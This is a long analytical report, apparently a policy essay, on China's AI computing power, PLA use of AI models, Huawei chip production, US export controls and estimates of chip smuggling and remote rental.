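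Each of these bodies has an interest in what it reports. The Pentagon asks Congress for money to counter the PLA. Congress created the commission in 2000 to look for security risks in trade with China, according to USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026). A report that found none would be surprising. The commission's 30 recommendations this year include tighter conditions on exports of advanced AI chips, according to Radio Free Asia (2026). A finding that controls are working but that China is getting round them would help anyone arguing for stricter controls.

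The intelligence agencies have less obvious policy goals than the Pentagon, and the two don't always agree. In March the agencies judged that China does not plan to invade Taiwan in 2027, whereas the Pentagon had said that China was preparing to be able to win such a war by then (both reported in Taipei Times, 2026). These statements are compatible, because one is about plans and the other about ability. Still, someone who read only one would get a quite different impression from someone who read only the other, and the same is likely to be true of official assessments of AI.

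Beijing rejected the Pentagon's report, but the objections reported in The EurAsian Times' *U.S.-China Tensions Escalate; Beijing Slams U.S. Report On Nuclear Silos* were about nuclear missiles and the border with India. In *The season for speculation*, a column in the state magazine Beijing Review, Liang Xiao (2026) called the report a rushed, last-minute submission and noted that it appeared after the Senate had already passed the year's defence bill. The link with the budget is a fair point, but it doesn't answer the claims about AI. The universities in the Reuters investigation didn't respond to requests for comment.

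### Chinese commercial models and the claims about Zhipu

The joint House report of November 2026 goes further than the other three on the PLA's use of commercial models. According to *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026), a rewritten agency story, the committees found procurement records in which the military sought servers able to run DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen for a command system. The PLA was also using such models in cyber training exercises, and had explored running them, along with Moonshot's Kimi and MiniMax's models, on isolated internal networks. Some uses were mundane, such as writing medical records.

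Probasco and colleagues found signs that the PLA is using Chinese language models trained on American chips. Such use is plausible, since the models are free to download and most armies would try them. But it is very weak evidence about the companies that developed them, because a developer that publishes its model's parameters can't control who uses them, and the PLA can use Meta's open models in the same way.

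The allegation about Zhipu is more serious because it involves direct contact. The committees reported that people linked to a PLA cyber intelligence unit had visited the company's Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026. The public account doesn't include what they discussed. The visitors may have been arranging a secret project, buying a product or watching a demonstration.

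The House Homeland Security Committee's report lists a classified annex on Zhipu and the PLA's Cyberspace Force, and that annex may hold better evidence. Zhipu was already on the Entity List. The visits are a good reason for suspicion and further investigation, but they don't establish that Zhipu builds weapons or cyber tools for the PLA. The chairmen are also campaigning to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and critical infrastructure, and a link between the PLA and a leading developer helps their case.

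American lists of companies with alleged military ties aren't conclusive either. The Pentagon added Alibaba and Baidu to its list in February 2026, but CNA's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) reports that the US government has approved shipments of AI chips to companies on the list. The officials who approved the sales either didn't regard a listing as proof that chips would reach the PLA or accepted the risk.

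### Does a lead of a few months matter in war?

All this evidence is about how armies use AI, which may matter more in a war than which country has the best model. The Cipher Brief dismisses a lead of a few months because armies take years to absorb new technology. Aaron Estes, a former US defence and intelligence official, told the publication that once models are "good enough", the advantage goes to whoever has better operational data, deploys the models faster and connects them to command systems.

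The argument is plausible but has a gap. A delay in bringing models into service changes the lead only if one army is slower than the other. Suppose American models are seven months ahead. If both armies take three years to bring a new model into service, the American army will be using a model seven months ahead of the PLA's. If the PLA took two years and the Americans three, the PLA's model would be five months ahead, despite China's weaker laboratories.

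The argument depends on which military adopts AI faster, but The Cipher Brief offers no measurements. It asserts that China can put its technology sector to work for the military "tomorrow", while the United States has to pass a bill first. The procurement studies partly support this, since the PLA sets short deadlines and hires hundreds of young companies. But a six-month contract produces a prototype, and Estes identifies the step from prototype to trusted use as the Pentagon's biggest obstacle. There is no obvious reason that step should be easier for the PLA, particularly if its officers are as weak as it fears.

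The United States has also had mixed results in getting advanced AI to its military. Anthropic was the first company to put frontier models on classified government networks, so at least some military users have had very good models without waiting many years. The Pentagon then declared the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to drop its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, which shows that having the best model doesn't guarantee that a country's army can use it.

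The Chinese approach also has a practical advantage, because an army can run an open-weight model on its own machines. The Pentagon can use OpenAI's models only through the cloud, according to The Cipher Brief, and in a war the enemy will try to cut that connection. An open-weight model may be several months behind the best and still be more useful to a unit that has lost its connection. The US Army is working on AI for those conditions, but the project was announced only in March 2026.

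How long adoption takes also depends on the use. Putting AI into a missile or an aircraft requires years of testing, so a laboratory lead of a few months probably makes little difference there. An analyst can start using a better model to summarise reports within days of getting access. Cyber operations are closer to the analyst's case, and the lead there may already be short. An American developer reported in September that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattacks about as well as an American model from five months earlier. War can also speed up adoption. Carlos Perez of TrustedSec cites Ukraine, where soldiers have built AI into drone operations and adapted it during the fighting.

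A lead of a few months is therefore probably meaningless for most weapons, but it could matter a great deal in cyber operations and intelligence analysis if the military has access to its country's best models. How quickly each military puts models to use could easily matter more than a seven-month difference between laboratories, but public evidence doesn't show whether the PLA or the American armed forces are faster.

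## How much computing power China owns

Published figures for China's share of the world's computing power range from about 5% to 21%. Much of the spread comes from what they count, such as all computers or only AI chips, and chips owned by Chinese companies or chips located in China. Researchers mainly estimate computing power by tracking chip sales through company accounts, looking for data centres, or starting from the Chinese government's own totals.

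### Following chips from seller to owner

Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Each of the top American technology companies owned more than that, and Google alone had roughly a quarter.

Epoch first works out how many AI chips Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon and Huawei have delivered, using earnings reports, analysts' research and press reports. It then assigns the chips to owners. China's legal purchases are easier to identify than most because Nvidia and AMD designed special chips, such as the H20, to stay within US export controls, and nearly all of those went to Chinese buyers. Epoch adds Huawei's Ascend chips and converts everything to H100-equivalents. The 5% figure covers companies based in mainland China, so it isn't an estimate of what the state owns.

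Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* allows for error by repeating its calculation many times with different plausible values for the number of chips and each buyer's share. The published figure is the median result, and the range runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile. A country's share is probably more reliable than its count, because some errors cancel. If Nvidia shipped more chips than Epoch thinks, the estimates for the United States and China are probably both too low, and China's 5% share would hardly change. Timing can still cause errors, because Epoch counts a chip when its maker books the sale, which can be months before anyone switches it on.

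Google had around 5 million H100-equivalents, about a quarter of the world total, which implies about 20 million worldwide and a little over 1 million for China. In early January, The Decoder reported a world total of more than 15 million. That figure came from the first release of Epoch's sales data, which presumably lacked many of the chips sold late in 2025.

The 5% excludes smuggled chips, chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, and chips made by Huawei's Chinese rivals. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, estimates the rivals' chips at about 200,000 H100-equivalents. Alibaba's chip division had sold the most, an estimated 470,000 chips, but they are much slower than H100s and equal only 70,500 of them. Cambricon's 170,000 chips equal about 44,000 H100s. The figures for some smaller makers stop in mid-2025, so the true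 total at the end of the year was probably higher.

Adding these rivals raises China's share to about 6%. Adding Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggled chips, 660,000 H100-equivalents, raises it to a little over 9%. A newer estimate, listed in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, uses customs records and Chinese production to work out where chips ended up. By that estimate, about 10% of the AI compute since 2022 went to China and 72% to the United States. The two results for China are close, which is encouraging, but both come from Epoch AI and probably share its numbers for Huawei. For compute within China's borders, 9% or 10% is a better estimate than 5%.

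### Looking for data centres

An older estimate of China's share, 15%, is still quoted. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025), written for the research firm Sinolytics, gives it alongside about 70% for the United States and credits Epoch AI. The estimate comes from Epoch's list of known clusters, which are large groups of AI chips that work together. In March 2025 the list had 850,000 H100-equivalents in the United States and 110,000 in China, according to *US vs China*, a website that compares the two countries. The list covers only 10% to 20% of the world's cluster capacity, according to the same site.

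With so much missing, China's share of the known clusters can differ greatly from its share of all chips. If China had 8% of the world's compute, and researchers had found a fifth of the Chinese clusters but only a tenth of the others, China's share of the list would be about 15%. The list could also understate China's share. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat the Chinese entries as lower bounds, because the list includes only verified systems and China is secretive about its computing infrastructure. The share also depends on which clusters in the dataset are counted. Visuals for Humans' *Compute Power by Geography* puts it at 10.8%, based on the 482 clusters with a confirmed location and speed.

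The 15% and the 5% also differ in what they count and when. The 15% comes from a list of clusters, which can include smuggled chips that the ownership count behind the 5% leaves out. The 15% is also older, and Epoch AI finds that the share Chinese companies own has fallen over time. The ownership count is the better guide because it tries to cover every major maker's sales, whereas the cluster list covers only the sites researchers know about.

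A census is more useful for judging a single site. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), a study for Epoch AI, used satellite images to examine the equipment that removes heat from the chips at a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia. From the type, size and number of cooling units, it estimated that four buildings could support 286 megawatts of computing equipment. The estimate excludes the northern part of the campus, where nearly identical buildings had too few cooling towers for AI servers. Water vapour above a cooling tower and the coloured "ghosts" that spinning fans leave in satellite images helped to show that three of the four buildings were running.

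Satellite images don't show which chips are inside. Cottier and Bye assumed that Huawei had filled the buildings with the mix of chips it was selling four months earlier. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* also allows for empty racks, using a reported occupancy rate of about 76% for the area. It estimates that the campus holds roughly 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B, together equivalent to 81,000 H100s. The 90% range runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, about a fourfold spread even for a carefully studied and well-photographed campus.

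Horinger has about 7% of the compute of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Cottier and Bye searched China's main data-centre regions and found only two sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. One is in Ulanqab, also in Inner Mongolia, where Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* estimates the site's compute at 123,000 H100-equivalents, possibly for ByteDance.

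China looks much stronger when measured by data-centre capacity instead of chips. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026), a study for the research firm SemiAnalysis, mapped more than 1,000 Chinese facilities and put their capacity at over 24 gigawatts, against 56 for the United States. The Chinese figure includes ordinary data centres, and some of the space is vacant. China has empty data centres and a shortage of AI capacity at the same time because operators built many of the older sites for small customers. Everlyn and colleagues also found that earlier published estimates of China's data-centre capacity differed by a factor of 15. One reason is that ByteDance, which occupies about a fifth of the capacity, is a private company and rents nearly all of its share.

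### The government's totals

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology publishes a national total for what it calls intelligent computing. It uses exaflops, and one exaflop is a billion billion operations a second, or 1,000 petaflops. Tao gives the total for June 2025 as 788 exaflops at 16-bit precision. An H100 reaches 989 trillion operations a second at that precision, which is about 0.99 petaflops, so the conversion is:

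788,000 petaflops ÷ 0.989 petaflops per H100 ≈ 797,000 H100-equivalents

Five per cent of 15 million is 750,000, so Epoch AI's estimate seems to agree closely with the Chinese government's figure of 800,000. This is partly luck, because the official figure is from six months earlier, when the world had fewer chips and 800,000 was a larger share of the total than it would have been in January. The official figure also presumably includes smuggled chips and those made by Huawei's rivals, since the government has no obvious reason to exclude them.

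Later totals are much higher.

| Date | Official total, exaflops | H100-equivalents, if 16-bit |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 788 | 0.80 million |
| December 2025 | 1,590 | 1.61 million |
| June 2026 | 2,185 | 2.21 million |
| September 2026 | 2,592 | 2.62 million |

The June 2026 total comes from Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing capacity reaches 2,185 EFLOPS* (2026), and the September total comes from 周 and 赵's *我国智能算力规模达2592EFLOPS* (2026). The December figure comes from a government speech that a reader mentioned in a comment on the ChinaTalk article, so it may not use the ministry's definitions.

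Neither news story gives the number format, but the June 2026 total is probably a 16-bit figure. China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026) reports that the total was 177% higher than a year before. That implies a June 2025 total of 789 (2,185 divided by 2.77), practically the same as the figure that Tao labels as 16-bit. If officials had switched to 8-bit figures, the H100-equivalents for 2026 would halve, because an H100 is twice as fast at 8-bit precision as at 16-bit.

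Epoch's ownership estimate is for the end of 2025, so that is the fairest date for a comparison. The official total for that date converts to 1.6 million H100-equivalents. Epoch's count of legal purchases and Huawei chips is a little over 1 million. Adding smuggled chips and those from other Chinese makers brings that to about 1.9 million. The official total falls between these two figures, so it is believable as a rough count of the AI chips in China.

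Its growth is harder to explain. Xinhua reported an increase of 146% in the year to September 2026, which implies about 1,054 exaflops in September 2025. To reach 1,590 by December, China would have had to add more than 540,000 H100-equivalents in three months, about as many as Huawei produced in the whole year. Perhaps operators switched on many chips late in the year, or the December speech used a wider definition. Tao reports that IDC, a market research firm, had projected only 1,037 exaflops for the end of 2025.

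Local figures allow another rough check on Epoch's satellite estimate for the VNET campus. Ulanqab has 172,000 petaflops in operation, more than 95% of it intelligent computing, according to The Next Web's *Inner Mongolia signs $27bn of AI computing projects*. If that is measured at 16-bit precision, the intelligent computing would equal around 165,000 H100s. Epoch's estimate for the campus alone is three quarters of that, which is plausible because the city has other AI data centres too.

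Electricity doesn't rule out the national total either. Horinger's computing equipment uses about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, so 2.6 million would need around 5.5 gigawatts, less than a quarter of the capacity that Everlyn and colleagues mapped. But the chips would have to be spread over many sites, because holding the June 2026 total would take 27 campuses of Horinger's present size, and few in China are that big. TechNode's *China targets 9,800 EFLOPS of intelligent computing capacity by 2030* (2026) mentions 52 facilities with more than 10,000 AI chips each.

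Some installed capacity may also be idle. The ministry put the utilisation rate of computing facilities at 71.4% in June 2026. If that applied to AI chips, about 1.6 million of the 2.2 million H100-equivalents would have been in use, but the rate is for computing facilities in general and Xinhua doesn't define it. American companies have idle chips too, so discounting only the Chinese total would be unfair. Officials seem to regard idle capacity as a problem. He Baohong, chief engineer of a research academy under the ministry, said that policy attention had shifted from building facilities to whether companies can find and use the capacity.

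Counting by peak speed can understate a chip's usefulness as well as overstate it. ChinaTalk estimates that China bought about 1.5 million H20s, which count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents, but the H20 has so much memory bandwidth that it is arguably better than an H100 at running a finished model. An A100 from 2020 counts as about a third of an H100 for as long as it stays in the total. ChinaTalk doesn't subtract chips that have burned out, and it isn't clear whether the ministry does.

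The official totals, if accurate, suggest that China is roughly keeping its share of the world's computing power, not catching up. The Chinese total grew to about 2.5 times its earlier level in the year to September 2026. Worldwide capacity grew to 2.6 times its earlier level in a year, according to a summary in Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Keeping its share is still an achievement for China when American companies are spending so much. The ministry's target of 9,800 exaflops by 2030 would be about 10 million H100-equivalents, less than half of what Epoch expects Nvidia to ship in 2026.

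A far larger claim, which goes back to the South China Morning Post, is that China has "dark" compute thousands of times greater than a public ranking shows. A ratio that large can arise without secret machines. The best-known public ranking, the TOP500 list of supercomputers, includes only machines whose owners submit a test result, and Chinese owners have largely stopped doing so. It also measures speed at 64-bit precision, where an H100's peak is about a fifteenth of its 16-bit peak. Dividing a national total of 16-bit peak speeds by the combined speed of the few Chinese entries on such a list produces an enormous number, but most of the "dark" compute would be in ordinary commercial data centres that the ministry already counts.

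The 21% figure has a similar problem. Wu Hequan of the Chinese Academy of Engineering said at a conference that China had 21% of global computing capacity and the United States had 46% (Li, 2026, *China’s share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030*, Global Times). He seems to have meant computing of all kinds, including the ordinary servers that support China's many phones, websites and office systems. Those servers are of little use for training a frontier model.

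### Huawei and the limits on Chinese production

In 2025 Huawei overtook Nvidia as the leading source of AI compute in China, at least by rated speed, after Nvidia's official sales there paused. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* put Huawei's shipments at 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025. At ChinaTalk's conversion rates, the 2025 chips are equivalent to about 550,000 Nvidia H100s.

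Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million chips in 2026, with the combined computing power of 880,000 H100s, and Nvidia to make 5.9 million, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Huawei would make about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, each with about a seventh of the computing power on average, so it would produce under 4% as much compute. Even at the extremes of Epoch's ranges, Huawei would produce only 6% as much as Nvidia.

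Huawei's Ascend chips need processor dies (the pieces of silicon that do the calculations) and fast memory beside them, and Huawei has trouble getting enough of either. Much of its past output contained foreign parts. Engineers who took apart an Ascend 910C found dies from TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, and memory from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix. In 2024 Huawei bought about $500 million of TSMC wafers through a shell company, despite the export controls.

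Huawei now depends more on SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker. Export controls prevent SMIC from buying the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, so its best process fits about half as many transistors into a square millimetre as the one TSMC uses for Nvidia's newest chips. Huawei could make up for this with larger dies, but a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. In an example from Epoch, if 70% of the 137-square-millimetre dies for a Huawei phone chip worked, only 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies would at the same defect rate. Huawei probably made the dies in its newer Ascend 950 smaller, at roughly 400 square millimetres, so that more of them would work. At that defect rate, 35% would, compared with 18% of dies the size of the 910C's, which are about 665 square millimetres.

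Memory is currently the tighter limit. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacked memory chips placed next to the processor so that data reaches it quickly. Chinese firms stockpiled about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM in late 2024, before US controls on it took effect, and Epoch expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. China's own production, mainly at the memory maker CXMT, is only beginning to grow.

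| Chip | Number in 2026 | Likely memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower Chinese memory, no HBM |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled and smuggled HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

Half of Huawei's chips will therefore have no HBM. The 950PR has half the memory bandwidth of the older 910C. Huawei designed it for the stage of running a model that needs the least bandwidth, when the model processes a user's question before starting to answer. Epoch calls its smuggling figures highly speculative, but they affect only part of the total. Its estimate of 1.5 million chips closely matches the number Huawei expected to ship, according to the Wall Street Journal.

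Forecasters have underestimated Huawei's chip production before. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a Council on Foreign Relations paper that argues for keeping export controls, tested what it called "very aggressive" assumptions, starting with 800,000 chips in 2025. That was double the highest public estimate at the time, and it almost exactly matches SemiAnalysis's and Epoch AI's estimates for 2025. But even with 2 million chips in 2026, Huawei would produce only 4% as much compute as Nvidia, because Nvidia's chips are improving so quickly.

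More optimistic forecasts often rely on sales. Huawei expects about $12 billion of revenue from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*. The forecast is based on existing orders from companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. These orders show strong demand, but they are weaker evidence of how many chips can be made. The same article describes Chinese factories as barely able to keep up.

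*Escape Velocity*, by the American consultancy Futurum, goes further and predicts that China will stop depending on foreign AI processors in 2027 or 2028. It bases this partly on Huawei's quarterly revenue from AI processors, which rose almost 14-fold in nine quarters, to $4.73 billion at the end of 2025. Four such quarters would bring in nearly $19 billion, but Huawei itself expects $12 billion for 2026, so Futurum's and Huawei's figures probably cover different products. Futurum acknowledges that SMIC has to work without the most advanced lithography machines.

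Supplying its own market with AI chips is an easier goal for China than matching American computing power. Morgan Stanley expects Chinese companies to supply 86% of China's AI chip market in 2030, according to Wccftech's *Huawei Is The Biggest Winner In China’s AI Market After NVIDIA Pullout*. China could reach that share and still be far behind the United States in total computing power, because the share would also rise if Nvidia sold fewer chips there.

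The best technical reason for optimism is that Huawei is good at connecting chips. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 of them through a single fast network, compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack, and Huawei plans to ship a system of up to 8,192 before the end of 2026. In the larger system, data travelling between distant chips passes through shared links that can become congested, and Huawei hasn't published the measurements outsiders need to judge how well it works. Huawei's software is also less mature than Nvidia's. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but couldn't complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. Chinese developers have a strong incentive to fix such problems while Nvidia's chips are scarce, so Huawei's software could improve faster than its hardware.

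## Licensed, smuggled and rented American chips

DeepSeek could go back to Nvidia because Chinese companies have never completely lost access to American chips. They buy some chip models legally, get others from smugglers, and rent time on chips in data centres abroad. Nvidia reports its legal sales to shareholders. Smuggling and renting together probably supply more computing power than legal sales, but they are much less well documented.

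### How the rules changed, 2022 to mid-2026

In October 2022 BIS began requiring licences for chips that exceeded limits on both computing speed and the speed of their links to other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which calculated about as fast as the A100 and H100 but had slower links. Chinese customers bought them for a year. In October 2023 BIS set much stricter limits on computing speed, so Nvidia designed the H20, which has about 15% of the computing speed of the H200.

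The 2023 rules also covered Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. From 17 November that year, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring (2026), a seller needed a licence to supply advanced chips to a company headquartered in China, even if the chips were going elsewhere. In December 2024 BIS extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory.

The Biden administration issued its last and broadest measure, the AI Diffusion Rule, in January 2025. It would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide and sorted countries into tiers. Each country in the middle tier, which included Switzerland and Saudi Arabia, could have imported the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s between 2025 and 2027, according to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs: Loaded Assumptions in US AI Policy* (2025). A country could have doubled its allowance by adopting similar controls. The Trump administration announced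 in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and took 18 months to issue a replacement.

In April 2025 the administration imposed a licence requirement on the H20, which stopped sales. It lifted the restriction in July, but Beijing then restricted imports of the chip, so sales did not resume.

In December 2025 President Trump went further and agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, which matches the H100's peak speed and has more memory. BIS's default had been to refuse such applications, but from 15 January 2026 it considered them case by case. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, exporters had to certify that American buyers had enough supply, get a third party in the United States to test the chips, and set up safeguards against unsuitable customers and remote users. BIS also reportedly capped licences at 75,000 chips per customer.

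### The rule of November 2026

None of these measures stopped Chinese companies from renting chips they were not allowed to buy. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing capacity over a network was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). As recently as 31 May 2026, BIS (2026) said in guidance that genuine data-centre operators who were following the rules could carry on.

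That changed on 16 November 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule, meaning one that takes effect before public comment. The rule took effect on 19 November. It refers to AI as "super intelligence", the term officials must use under a recent executive order.

The main change applies worldwide. A company now needs a licence to ship advanced chips to a data centre if it knows that the centre will supply "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, or in Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance. That measure multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in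 each number it processes. For an H100 the calculation is:

1,979 × 8 = 15,832 units per chip

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips

The threshold is low compared with the deals that have become public. Tencent's agreement with a Japanese cloud company, for example, covers 15,000 Nvidia B200 chips, each about 2.5 times as fast as an H100, so the deal is roughly 50 times the limit. BIS also adds together data centres that share their work over a network, so splitting a cluster between linked sites isn't enough to avoid the rule.

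Data centres already serving Chinese companies on this scale must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". This could be awkward for operators, because Chinese customers have reserved much of the capacity in Southeast Asia for five to seven years, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). An operator that ignores the deadline would keep its chips but might not be able to buy the next generation.

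BIS exempts "commercial recommender systems", which choose the products or videos that people see on shopping sites and social media. ByteDance and Alibaba both run large ones. The exemption could be hard to police because the same chips can also train language models.

The rule also lists five countries where BIS sees a high risk that chips will be diverted: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Exporters now need a licence to ship advanced chips to any customer there, except companies with an American parent if the exporter meets reporting requirements. Under that exemption, Amazon or Microsoft can still equip a data centre in Malaysia without a licence. The exemption applies only to the five-country requirement, not to the separate worldwide limit on serving Chinese customers. Another provision makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to use foreign factories such as TSMC's.

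BIS formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its licence category for AI model parameters. It kept the worldwide reach of an older rule that applies US controls to advanced chips made abroad with American technology.

The new rule may not last in this form. BIS still regulates the chips rather than the rental service because its authority over rented computing is in doubt. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group, argues in its paper *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* that Congress should settle the matter, and a bill is before the Senate. Morrison Foerster calls some of what BIS wrote about the legal status of earlier rentals "contestable", so an operator that loses a large contract might go to court.

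The politics of the rule are also unsettled. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it instead of the Commerce Department. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official quoted in TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*, took this as a sign that Commerce had resisted the rule "to the bitter end". The rule came out three days before Trump was due to meet Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that Trump has threatened or imposed technology restrictions before such meetings. He may therefore be willing to bargain the rule away. Rhodium Group, in its 2 December note *Recursive Self-Denial*, thought the most likely outcome was a muddled policy somewhere between strict enforcement and a deal.

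### Legal sales

Legal sales are the easiest of the three routes to measure because the sellers are public companies and made most of the chips specifically for China. ChinaTalk estimates that, before any H200 sales, China had legally bought a little over 460,000 H100-equivalents from Nvidia and AMD, with a range of 395,000 to 570,000.

| Rules in force | Chip | Number sold to China | H100-equivalents |
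|---|---|---|---|
| Before October 2022 | A100 | 198,000 | 62,000 |
| October 2022 to October 2023 | A800 | 121,000 | 38,000 |
| October 2022 to October 2023 | H800 | 116,000 | 116,000 |
| October 2023 to April 2025 | H20 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 |
| After October 2023 | AMD's MI308X | 32,500 | 22,000 |

The rules reduced what Chinese buyers got for their money more than they reduced the number of chips. China paid almost $18 billion for its H20s, or about $80,000 per H100-equivalent of computing power, while an H100 itself cost around $25,000. The H20's fast memory narrows the difference for running models, but the chip was a very expensive way to buy computing power for training.

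The H200 offered much better value. On 17 November 2026 Nvidia told analysts that in its third quarter it had sold China $2.4 billion of licensed data-centre products from its Hopper generation, which includes the H200. It had stopped shipping the chips, and its forecast included no further licensed Hopper sales, according to *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026), a Bloomberg story in Deccan Chronicle.

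Nvidia gave the total in dollars, so the number of chips has to be estimated. At $25,000 each, $2.4 billion would buy 96,000 chips. The true number is probably lower, since an H200 costs more than an H100 and the total may include other parts of the servers. Even 96,000 is little more than the reported cap for one customer. CNA reported that the US government had approved sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China, so 96,000 would be about a tenth of the approved number. Still, that quarter's H200 sales may have added over 40% as much computing power as all the H20s sold in 18 months.

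The shipments stopped while American permission was still in place. Beijing's own policy is the most likely explanation, though Nvidia may also prefer to make newer chips for other customers. China has banned foreign AI chips from data centres that receive state funds, according to Tom's Hardware, and earlier in 2026 ChinaTalk described orders for the H200 as stuck in "regulatory limbo". Rhodium Group interprets these limits as a deliberate choice by Beijing to give up useful chips now so that Chinese manufacturers have customers.

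What Chinese developers do is in some tension with that policy. The US government said in July that Moonshot had bought Nvidia's newer Blackwell systems and rented more abroad to help train its models, including Kimi K3. Ferreira (2026) points out in *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3* that, if that is right, Moonshot got round both American export controls and Chinese import controls.

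### How researchers estimate smuggling

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that chips equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s were smuggled into China through 2025. Epoch combined two separate estimates of the total, one based on chips leaving the legitimate market outside China and the other on chips reaching buyers inside it.

Epoch added up the chips that indictments and press investigations outside China allege were missing or diverted. The total reached about 282,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Nearly 90% of that comes from two cases, the Supermicro prosecution and the press reports about Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. No court has ruled on most of the allegations, and some of the chips may never have reached China. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors specify only $510 million of servers that arrived in China, out of the $2.5 billion allegedly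 diverted.

Epoch therefore reduces the total to allow for false or exaggerated claims, then increases it to allow for smuggling that nobody noticed. The increase has much more influence on the result. Epoch's central guess is that about a quarter of smuggling comes to light, partly because that is roughly the detection rate for tax evasion, but it considers anything from 10% to 80% plausible. Suppose that 150,000 H100-equivalents of the alleged chips really did reach China:

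| Share of smuggling detected | Implied total |
|---|---|
| 80% | 190,000 |
| 25% | 600,000 |
| 10% | 1.5 million |

All three rows are based on the same evidence. Epoch's full calculation from this end gives a median of 530,000, with a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

Selling export-controlled chips is not illegal inside China, so dealers advertise and sometimes talk to journalists. Epoch estimates the number of dealers in 2024 (38 to 150), multiplies it by a typical dealer's estimated annual sales (about 200 to 12,000 chips), and adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports. This gives a median of 700,000 chips and an even wider range, up to 2.3 million.

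The two medians are close, which is mildly reassuring, but the estimates are not fully independent, because both use press reports and probably count some of the same chips. Other published estimates are related too. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought 140,000 chips into China in 2024, and Epoch modelled its dealer calculation on that work. ChinaTalk started from the same CNAS figure and reached a total of 452,000 H100-equivalents. Its estimate for 2025 alone rose by 30%, from 240,000 to 312,000, when the Supermicro case became public.

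Customs records offer evidence of smuggling that doesn't depend on indictments or dealers. When one country exports a server to another, both should record it. In September 2026 Epoch AI compared these records for 2024 and 2025 and found that China had recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia had recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The $3.2 billion gap is consistent with sellers hiding the shipments from Malaysian officials and buyers, who are breaking no Chinese law, declaring them on arrival.

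But trade statistics often disagree for innocent reasons. Importers usually include freight and insurance in the value, and the two countries may classify goods differently or disagree about where a shipment started. These effects would have to be unusually large to explain a sixfold difference, so smuggling probably accounts for much of it. Not all servers contain AI chips, but if the whole $3.2 billion was spent on AI servers with the same mix of chips as in the Supermicro case, it would have bought about 180,000 H100-equivalents, a little over a quarter of Epoch's median of 660,000. The two figures can't be added together, because Epoch's estimate already covers smuggling by every route, including Malaysia.

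Smuggled chips may also be less useful than their number suggests. Journalists have mostly found dealers selling a few hundred chips at a time, but training a frontier model takes many thousands working together. ChinaTalk notes that Nvidia would not service clusters of smuggled chips, though it is unclear how much that matters if other engineers can repair them. Developers probably rent some of these chips within China. *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) describes documents, obtained by Bloomberg, in which Moonshot agrees to rent 32 servers in China with Nvidia's banned B300 chips. Moonshot disputes the documents. At the usual eight chips per server, the deal would cover only 256 chips.

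### How much China rents abroad

Remote access may be the largest of the three routes, but it has the weakest data. Cassia King's 2026 post *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives the widest published bounds, from 670,000 to about 9 million H100-equivalents.

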